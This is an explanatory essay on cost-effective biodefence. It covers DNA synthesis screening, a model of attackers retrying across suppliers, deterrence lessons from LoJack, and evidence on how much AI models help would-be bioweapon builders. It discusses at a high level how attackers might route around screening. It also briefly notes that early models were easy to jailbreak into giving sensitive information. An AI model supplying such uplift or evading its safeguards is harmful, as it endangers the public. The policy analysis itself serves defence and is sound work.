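# Cost-effective biodefence with a light burden on industry

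## What low-burden biodefence is and the argument for it

Biodefence means preventing, detecting and limiting harm from pathogens and toxins, whether they occur naturally, leak from a laboratory or are released by an attacker. Low-burden biodefence aims to make biological weapons harder to develop while asking little of the companies and scientists whose products an attacker might misuse. The Washington think tank CSIS urged the United States to pursue much the same approach, which it called a "high-return, low-cost biodefense policy", in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. It singled out AI models and the sale of made-to-order DNA as places to act.

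### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to get through several stages. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups them into a planning phase and a physical phase. In the planning phase, the attacker decides to attack, learns the science, finds methods and settles on a series of steps. Some plans also include designing an organism or toxin to have new properties. The physical phase starts with acquiring equipment, everyday supplies and biological material such as samples or DNA. Laboratory work follows, and then release, after which a contagious agent may spread without further help. Real projects rarely follow this order exactly, because experiments fail and people go back and change the plan. The difficulty of the physical work also varies a great deal from one agent to another.

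Governments can act at four points along this path. First, they can have AI developers limit what their models will help with, which mainly affects planning. Second, they can control materials by checking buyers or restricting the most dangerous goods. Third, they can detect outbreaks early through hospitals, laboratories and wastewater monitoring, and investigators who can trace an agent to its source may deter would-be attackers. Fourth, they can protect people with vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and hospitals that can cope with an outbreak.

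Protection helps against any outbreak, but proponents of starting with other measures argue that it takes time to put in place. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) and written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, treats vaccines and protective equipment as the long-term solution and controls on DNA as a way to hold attackers back until those defences are ready. It cites the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, which was the fastest in history but still left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage.

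### States, small groups and individuals

How much a control matters depends on who is attacking. According to CSIS, the US biological weapons programme employed around 4,500 people during the Second World War on a multiyear budget of $60 million, and Japan's employed roughly 3,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars. It completed many of the steps but failed. In 2017, two Canadian scientists doing medical research recreated the extinct horsepox virus for $100,000, using DNA from a commercial supplier.

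CSIS sees these cases as showing a long decline in the barriers to biological weapons. The trend is probably real, but the cases are not quite alike, since the Canadians were scientists doing legitimate work and Aum failed despite its millions. The clearer lesson is that small groups and lone individuals have to buy from outside suppliers, while a state can train its own staff, make its own DNA and keep the police away. Checks at the point of sale therefore mainly affect small groups and individuals, and do little to stop a government that wants a weapons programme.

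### Two kinds of AI model

General-purpose AI models, such as chatbots and the agents that companies build on them, learn from broad collections of text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot in almost any subject. Biological AI models learn from biological data and predict or design sequences and structures. Evo 2, for example, learned from more than 128,000 genomes. IFP reports that researchers have since used it to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

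CSIS expects general-purpose models to lower the knowledge barrier, so that more people could attempt what experts can already do, whereas future biological models might help someone make an agent worse than any now known. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse certain topics with little loss of usefulness. This is harder with a biological model because, as Batalis points out, its ability to understand and design living systems is what makes it useful to science. Many academic groups also release their models openly, so they cannot control later use.

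Both kinds of model produce only information. Turning a design into a weapon still requires laboratories, trained people, equipment and suppliers, though the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes these physical barriers as weakening. Making something physical from a digital design usually means buying DNA.

### Synthetic DNA and the companies that sell it

Synthetic DNA is DNA made to order from a sequence typed into a computer. A researcher sends the sequence to a DNA supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines, diagnostics, gene therapies and crops. Most rules also cover RNA, and the legal term for both is synthetic nucleic acid. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) classifies orders longer than 200 base pairs, the units of the DNA chain, as gene-length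 and calls shorter pieces oligos.

The security concern dates from 2002, when microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000. At today's commercial rates, the equivalent genetic material would cost less than $1,000, according to IFP. That figure excludes the laboratory, skilled people and failed attempts, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an attack, but it does show that price is no longer a barrier to obtaining the material.

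About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA. By IFP's count, 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, or roughly 70% in total. The US share of the global DNA synthesis market is larger when measured by value, at 55% according to Franz (2026) in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The wider trade, which includes sellers of shorter pieces, is far more spread out. RAND cites a list of about 1,000 companies in 81 countries.

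These differences affect any estimate of how much of the market is safe. Of those 1,000 companies, 69 are known to screen their orders and 16 are known not to, while the practices of most of the rest are unknown. Yet five large firms take an estimated 45–50% of global gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening. A small share of suppliers can therefore handle a large share of orders. The consortium has long said that its members hold around 80% of the gene synthesis market, but RAND notes that the figure dates from 2009 and that no one has verified it.

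### What screening involves

Suppliers screen both orders and customers. In sequence screening, software compares the order with databases of material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the order matches a sequence of concern, meaning one that the screening rule requires suppliers to flag, a person reviews it. Batalis divides customer screening into three checks: whether the customer is who they claim to be, whether they have the credentials for such material, and whether they have a valid need for it. These checks can be hard to automate because researchers often change institutions, and a supplier may not have heard of a legitimate start-up or small foreign institute.

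The supplier then ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. Most orders clear the automated stage without delay. Suppliers can also keep records, which would let investigators trace material that got through screening. Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the user's own laboratory, where no outside company sees each order, so the check has to happen in the machine itself or when someone buys it.

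Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private firms developed screening software in the mid-2000s, after the poliovirus work, and how the US government issued non-binding guidance in 2010. Screening is still optional for much of the market. Even the US policy of 5 November 2026 binds only recipients of federal life-science funding. The non-profit NTI wants Congress to close this gap (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

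### The argument in four premises

The case for putting low-burden safeguards near the front of biodefence policy needs four premises:

1. Most attackers depend on a few inputs.
2. Safeguards on those inputs raise attackers' costs substantially.
3. The safeguards cost legitimate users little.
4. The same money, effort and political attention would not reduce risk more elsewhere.

The first premise is that synthetic DNA is a chokepoint, meaning an input that nearly every attacker needs, that few sellers offer and that is hard to replace. Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged none as promising as synthetic DNA. IFP gives three reasons. Engineering a pandemic-capable pathogen almost always requires synthetic DNA, whereas many other inputs matter only for a narrow class of threats. Unlike an order for pipettes,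 an order for DNA can also indicate intent, because the sequence itself may be alarming. Finally, gene-length DNA is difficult to make well, so few companies sell it and buyers can't easily make it themselves.

That argument is good for engineered pandemic pathogens but weaker for biological attacks in general. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, worked with agents that occur in nature. IFP ranks live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint, because someone who already has one doesn't need to build it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objects that many ways of altering DNA do not start from synthesis, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*. Sentinel Bio has also become more guarded. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that technical advances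 have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own, and that synthesis screening as a whole could prove less robust than they had hoped. They are now starting a programme on other chokepoints, such as contract laboratories. So "a few inputs" in the first premise should be read as a short list that changes, with synthetic DNA at the top for now.

In the second premise, "costs" include the money, time and skill an attacker needs, as well as the risks of failing and being caught. Screening cannot return prices to their 2002 level, but a refused order delays the attacker and a reported one may bring police attention. How much this adds to an attacker's costs depends on how many suppliers screen and how well they do it. IFP's modelling suggests that patchy screening adds almost nothing.

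There is unusual agreement on the third premise. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined executives of DNA suppliers in signing FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which ranks screening among the "least disruptive biosecurity measures available". The letter concedes that evidence on the present threat from AI is mixed and bases its case partly on concerns that are decades older. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) expect "substantial benefits at modest cost", in part because free screening software already exists.

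Low-burden biodefence still imposes some burden on industry. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of the supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, says that screening is costly to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning revenue away. Gammack still wants a legal requirement, because a competitor that skips the checks may win the order. A mandate would add little cost for firms that already screen, and their rivals would bear most of the new cost. Support from firms that already screen shows that screening is workable at commercial scale, but it is weaker evidence of what screening would cost a small supplier starting from nothing.

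Much of the disagreement over these premises comes from treating "cheap", "effective" and "cost-effective" as the same thing. Self-attestation under the 2024 US framework was cheap because suppliers only had to declare that they screened, but later tests found that some who declared this did not screen well enough. A ban on selling DNA by mail would be effective against attackers who have to buy it, but ruinously expensive for medical research. A measure is cost-effective when it achieves a lot for what it costs, even if it is expensive. IFP cites one estimate that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would bring society £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, which would make it cost-effective.

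Even that ratio does not establish the fourth premise, because another use of the same pound might return more. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and 王 reports her view that more resources should go to vaccine development and hospital readiness, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics. Proponents can answer that those defences take years, and that their own field may well have cheap gains left because it is so small. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. But someone could accept this, along with the first three premises, and still think that the next pound or the next hour of a legislature's time should go to vaccines.

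## What it means to raise the cost of a biological attack

Safeguards on synthetic DNA and AI models work by raising the attacker's cost, in time, skill and risk as well as money.

Economists who study crime put such costs into a simple inequality. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, assumes that a thief steals a car only if

B(1 − p) − Jp ≥ C

Here B is the payoff from a successful theft, p is the chance of failure, J is the harm of going to jail, and C is the time and equipment the attempt uses whether or not it works. To fit a biological attack, the inequality must count the chance of arrest separately from the chance of failure, because a biological project can fail in the laboratory without anyone noticing, whereas the car model assumes that everyone who fails goes to jail.

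Delays and scarce skills raise C, refused orders raise p, and good police work makes jail more likely. Vaccines and prepared hospitals lower B, because an attack that does less damage is worth less to the attacker. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues base their strategy for the United States on this last idea in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), because they consider the older tools of denial and punishment "increasingly insufficient". RAND's nine-measure plan of August 2026 also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

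The inequality assumes that an attacker weighs gains against losses. Someone who expects to die in the attack may not care about jail, but a refused order would still delay them. This is one reason to assess each effect of a safeguard separately.

### Denial, deterrence and monitoring

IFP distinguishes three ways screening can work. In denial, the attacker tries to buy the material and the supplier refuses. In deterrence, the attacker expects trouble and never places the order. In monitoring, suppliers keep records and report suspicious orders, so an attempt gives investigators a lead even if the attacker later succeeds elsewhere.

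Denial works on reckless and cautious people alike, but it requires a supplier that recognises a bad order. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so it could work on someone who overestimates how many suppliers screen but not on someone who has never heard of screening. Monitoring requires someone to read the report and act on it.

IFP argues that critics focus too narrowly on denial, and that deterrence and monitoring matter at least as much. That may be right, but there is little direct evidence either way. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and people who were deterred can't be counted. Monitoring is also unfinished, since Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that Sentinel Bio was still looking to develop ways to pass signals of misuse to law enforcement, which they see as an increasingly crucial addition to refusals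 and access controls.

### What makes an input a chokepoint

Safeguards on an input do little if attackers can manage without it, so a chokepoint has to be widely needed, hard to replace and sold by few companies. Sentinel Bio also asks how much a supplier can learn about a buyer's intentions from an order, because the supplier has to tell a bad customer from thousands of good ones.

Sentinel Bio spent several months comparing more than 200 possible places to intervene. It started from an earlier RAND report and extended it with a research consultancy and three contractors. Specialised laboratory mice were a poor place to intervene because they matter for only some pathogens, so an attacker could switch to another pathogen. A standard growth medium for bacteria was also a poor choice because it is easy to replace, and hobbyists already make their own.

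Gene-length DNA did better on every count, but IFP gives no scores, so it is hard to judge by how much. The result also depends on length. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces (oligos) as make gene-length ones, and a short piece carries less information about its purpose. As long sequences become easier to assemble from short ones, DNA as a whole looks less like a chokepoint.

### A model of an attacker who can try again

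How much screening adds to an attacker's cost depends on how many suppliers do it. To estimate this, Sentinel Bio worked in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has spent more than 25 years on preventing biological misuse. They built a Markov chain, a model in which someone moves between a few situations with a set probability for each move. It follows one attacker who wants gene-length DNA by mail:

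1. Before ordering anything, the attacker may be deterred or the police may step in.
2. The attacker chooses a supplier. The order succeeds if the attacker has identified a supplier that doesn't screen, happens to pick one, or picks one whose screening misses the order.
3. If the supplier catches the order, it may report the attacker to the police.
4. An attacker who has failed, but whom nobody has arrested or discouraged, tries again.

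Sentinel Bio ran the model at different levels of coverage (the share of suppliers that screen) and effectiveness. Patchy coverage barely reduced risk, and raising it from 10% to 20% made little difference, because a determined attacker could still find a way past the few suppliers that screened. Risk began to fall quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. Sentinel Bio therefore set a target that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers should screen both orders and customers. IFP adds that 80% is a goal rather than a threshold, and that 75% would be far better than 30%.

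The model is unpublished, though Sentinel Bio offers it on request. IFP describes its steps but not the probabilities behind them, which could greatly affect the result. For example, the modellers varied deterrence and the chance of arrest together, so part of the steep section of the curve may come from their assumptions about deterrence. Sentinel Bio also funds screening tools and campaigns for the mandates that the result supports. It also commissioned RAND's European cost–benefit study, which separately assesses how far screening reduces risk. These are reasons to check whether the result holds up in a version that anyone can work through, though they don't show that the model is wrong.

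Here is such a version, as an illustration only. Let c be coverage, e the share of bad orders that a screening supplier catches, and s the chance that a blocked attacker is arrested or gives up. If the attacker picks suppliers at random, each order is blocked with probability ce and succeeds with probability 1 − ce. A blocked attacker tries again with probability 1 − s and is then back at the start. If P is the chance of eventually getting the material, then

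P = (1 − ce) + ce(1 − s)P

and solving for P gives

P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − s))

The table shows P when screening suppliers catch 90% of bad orders (e = 0.9).

| Coverage (c) | Persistent attacker (s = 0.1) | Middle case (s = 0.5) | Easily stopped attacker (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

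In the middle case, raising coverage from nothing to half of suppliers cuts the attacker's chances by 29 percentage points, and covering the other half cuts them by another 53. The gains grow with coverage, as Sentinel Bio found, because blocked attackers try again. If every blocked attacker stopped for good (s = 1), P would be 1 − ce, and each extra supplier would help as much as the last.

"Almost nothing" is too strong for the middle case, where 20% coverage already stops one attacker in ten, but it fits the persistent attacker much better. In this version too, the curve steepens steadily, with no sudden change at 50 or 60%.

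The illustration leaves out would-be attackers who are deterred before placing a first order. If a quarter of them never tried, every figure in the table would fall by a quarter, and 0.44 would become 0.33. The illustration also assumes that screening works well. If suppliers caught only half of bad orders, the middle case at 80% coverage would be 0.75 instead of 0.44. Sentinel Bio's target is for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and the industry is some way from that. IFP describes having a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome sent to its coworking space with no questions asked. It also concludes from several unpublished tests that screening across the industry is inadequate against determined actors.

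### The weakest link

One objection is that an attacker needs only one supplier. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that supports screening, warns that a single poorly regulated supplier can become "the loophole that defeats it for everyone". On this view, it hardly matters that 80% of suppliers screen, because attackers will go to the other 20%.

The objection is right when s is zero. A blocked attacker then never gives up or gets arrested, so the formula gives P = 1 unless every supplier screens perfectly. The objection is also right about someone who already knows which supplier doesn't screen, since that person's first order goes through. Suppose coverage is 80% but half of all attempts go to a supplier known not to screen. In the middle case, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.44 to 0.78, the same as if only 40% of suppliers screened.

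IFP replies that attackers often don't know which suppliers screen orders. Any order may therefore start an investigation, and some attackers will decide not to take that risk. This is why Sentinel Bio counts "strategic ambiguity" among its aims. A national mandate helps because an attacker has to assume that any supplier in the country may screen, even if some ignore the law. Voluntary screening in other countries makes it risky to assume that a foreign supplier doesn't screen. Public lists of certified suppliers reduce this uncertainty by showing attackers which suppliers to avoid.

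The reply is reasonable, but attackers already know some of the suppliers that screen. The large firms in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have said openly that they do, so an attacker can avoid them and gamble on the rest. The illustration also treats every attempt as independent, but an attacker can learn about a supplier from a refusal. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check how well screening works, too, since Sentinel Bio says that the tests of suppliers it has reviewed remain unpublished partly to preserve ambiguity.

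The share of suppliers that screen is a safer measure of coverage than the share of orders screened, because an attacker looking for a gap has no reason to use the same suppliers as ordinary customers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) repeats the consortium's old estimate that its members screen about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, which would more or less meet Sentinel Bio's target. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. As ChinaTalk points out, though, many tiny firms can distort the share of suppliers.

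Zakaria and colleagues want governments to treat adoption of screening as a spectrum rather than all or nothing, because several imperfect safeguards can together reduce risk if enough suppliers use them. This fits the model if small steps lead to broad coverage, but a few more suppliers volunteering to screen each year would not be enough.

### What car theft shows about uncertainty

IFP supports its reply with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Thieves could not tell which cars had one. IFP writes that theft fell sharply in cities that introduced the system, although fewer than 2% of cars carried it.

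This is a fair account of the original research. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, with no appreciable change in other crimes. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. In central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year. Ayres (2007), in *freakonomics of car theft*, attributes this to professional thieves becoming wary of stealing any car because they couldn't tell which ones were protected.

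People who bought LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit and other car owners received the rest, so too few people bought it. A DNA supplier that screens is in much the same position, since it pays the cost while the whole world shares the benefit.

The comparison is much weaker evidence of how much coverage is enough. LoJack worked at 2% coverage because car theft is a repeat business. Workshops that strip stolen cars for parts handle many cars, and a transmitter hidden in any one of them can lead the police there. NBER reports that LoJack helped to break up 53 such workshops in Los Angeles. If 2% of cars have the device, a workshop that takes in 100 stolen cars has an 87% chance of receiving at least one that has it. Someone who needs a single successful DNA order, in a market where 2% of suppliers screen, has at most a 2% chance of being screened.

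The two curves therefore have opposite shapes. LoJack's benefits came early, then flattened out as coverage rose. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied its introduction in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain models and owners could later stop paying for the service. When the share of those cars with active service fell from 100% to 60%, the reduction in thefts fell only from 51% to 44%. In Sentinel Bio's model, the same fall in coverage would undo much of the benefit.

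LoJack also made car thieves more likely to be arrested. According to NBER, the arrest rate was three times higher for stolen cars with the device than for those without it. A DNA supplier that merely cancels an order does not put the buyer at risk of arrest. If suppliers refuse orders but rarely report them, or if nobody follows up the reports, attackers have less reason to fear trying to buy DNA.

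Mexico may be a better guide than Boston to what a national screening law would do, because thieves there knew where the protection was. Ford advertised which models had LoJack, and the scheme ran in only four states. Similarly, anyone can look up which countries have a screening law. In Mexico, thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. In states without the scheme, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so 18% of the reduction had moved elsewhere. Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft had suggested that most of it had.

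Most of the thefts did not move, which is mildly encouraging. But stolen cars are bulky, and the increase was concentrated in states within 320 kilometres of the protected ones. DNA can be sent by post, so a larger share of demand could probably shift abroad. Gonzalez-Navarro concludes that higher levels of government may be better placed to deal with crimes that move easily. For DNA, this suggests shared rules among the main producing countries, or controls on imports from countries without such rules.

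### Three difficult attackers

Raising costs at the point of sale works best against people who have little money, little time and no other source of material.

A state programme can bear almost any cost that a supplier could impose. NTI looked at 44 countries and judged that 23 had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme at some point. It expects controls on materials or knowledge to have trouble stopping states, given their resources and the many legitimate uses of the same science. Paxton and Yassif also note in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that the treaty banning these weapons has no mechanism for monitoring or enforcement. NTI proposes changing incentives, which in the inequality means lowering what a government expects to gain. DNA screening contributes almost nothing to that, except perhaps when a state helps an outside group and wants to hide its involvement.

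An insider who works with live pathogens may have no money or organisation but can skip ordering DNA, so even 100% coverage would not affect the insider's chances. The useful controls here are limits on who may enter the laboratory and who may handle which samples, and checks that would reveal if something went missing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend safety rules for all laboratories, with stricter rules for riskier work. Casagrande's model could also be applied to collections of live pathogens, but it would describe outsiders asking for samples, not staff who already have them.

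A patient, well-funded group is the hardest of the three to judge, because screening affects it, though less strongly. Such a group can absorb refusals, hire skilled people and wait. It resembles the persistent attacker in the table, who still gets the material 80% of the time when four in five suppliers screen, and slightly more than half the time when all of them do.

Refusing orders is a poor defence on its own against a group that keeps trying, but each refusal is also a chance to detect the group. At 80% coverage, such a group would face an average of about 2.6 refusals before it succeeded. If suppliers only cancel the orders, the group loses some time, but if they also report them and somebody compares the reports, the police may have two or three leads before any material has shipped.

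## How much AI lowers the cost of an attack

AI could reduce the time and skill an attacker needs and make an attempt less likely to fail in the laboratory. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Even a perfect AI explanation of a published method gives no uplift to someone who would have found and understood the method anyway.

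### What tests, trials and forecasts measure

Estimates of how much AI helps attackers vary widely, largely because researchers measure different things. Test scores measure how well a model answers questions experts have written. Trials compare people with and without AI, but only on tasks that are safe and affordable to set. Forecasts can cover the whole path to an attack, including whether anyone wants to carry one out, but they depend on the forecasters' judgement.

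The early trials tested only written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one in which RAND researchers randomly assigned groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, then scored their plans for a biological attack. The groups with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. The study had 45 participants and used models that are now very old.

### Virology questions and other work at a computer

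The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions written by virologists about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. In 2025 the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Newer models are still far ahead of the experts, who averaged 0.221. Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its September 2026 system card, the safety report published with a new model.

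A low score can understate what a model knows, because the model may refuse to answer. SecureBio, which helped to create the virology test, found that two leading models declined between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related tests but did very well on the rest. High scores also need careful interpretation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the virology test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

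Uplift also depends on what a person can do with a model, which the model's own score doesn't measure. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which probably makes the novices look better by comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

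### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

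The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

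Four successes against five is very little evidence. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis, designed after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

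In the chat records, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Novices have trouble spotting such mistakes, which may help explain why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

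The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study used several of the same models. With AI, novices did about four times as well on computer tasks but barely better, if at all, at laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks differed, but it is the best available evidence that test scores overstate what a beginner can do with AI.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, since the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to join the steps into one project. It was harder in that participants could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. The funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Both advised on the design, but neither controlled it. Sentinel Bio's funding is little reason to doubt a small effect, because a large one would have helped its case for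 screening.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. Participants did most of their work before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

### What developers conclude about newer models

Developers have to judge each new model before release, which leaves little time for another trial of this size. Anthropic compares its models with two thresholds:

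- **CB-1** covers known kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit a world-leading specialist.

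Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in its June 2026 system card. It reached the same judgement on Opus 5 in its July card, and on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

Anthropic applies the CB-1 label as a precaution. It writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it "conservatively" treats its models as having done so. The label means that Anthropic cannot rule out that its models could seriously help people with basic training. It does not mean that anyone has observed such people succeed, so it does not contradict the laboratory trial.

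The CB-2 judgements were closer calls than they look. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has also revised the threshold for novel weapons, so judgements from different months may not be strictly comparable. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that several of these weaknesses remained.

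Anthropic also asked outside specialists to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. In a separate exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from those of general biologists when both groups had the model and someone skilled at using it. Reviewers noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

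Current models may therefore help trained people more than beginners. This is a problem for a policy that relies on DNA screening, because screening works best against people with little skill, money or patience. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* raises the related concern that AI could speed up state weapons programmes, which screening does little to stop.

The help is also growing quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November system card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of a 16-hour planning exercise. Graders thought that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed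 its mind, and he doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

These judgements all concern what a model can do, which may be much more than the public can get it to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Safeguards were weaker in mid-2025, and almost 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

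### What experts forecast

Neither a test nor a trial gives the probability of an attack. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, gives these medians for the experts:

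| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic about every 330 years, and a risk of 1.5% means one about every 67 years. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, nearly nine tenths of the increase. RAND uses these forecasts in its cost–benefit model of European screening, so their quality also affects that model's results.

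The 0.4% figure supports safeguards in general more strongly than it supports low-burden ones. It reflects DNA screening and AI safeguards combined, so it does not show what screening would achieve alone. The screening would be legally required in all major economies and would cover both customers and orders. For AI, the experts assumed protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and a rule that the most advanced models must stay proprietary. That rule would be a heavy demand on developers, because they could not release those models for anyone to download.

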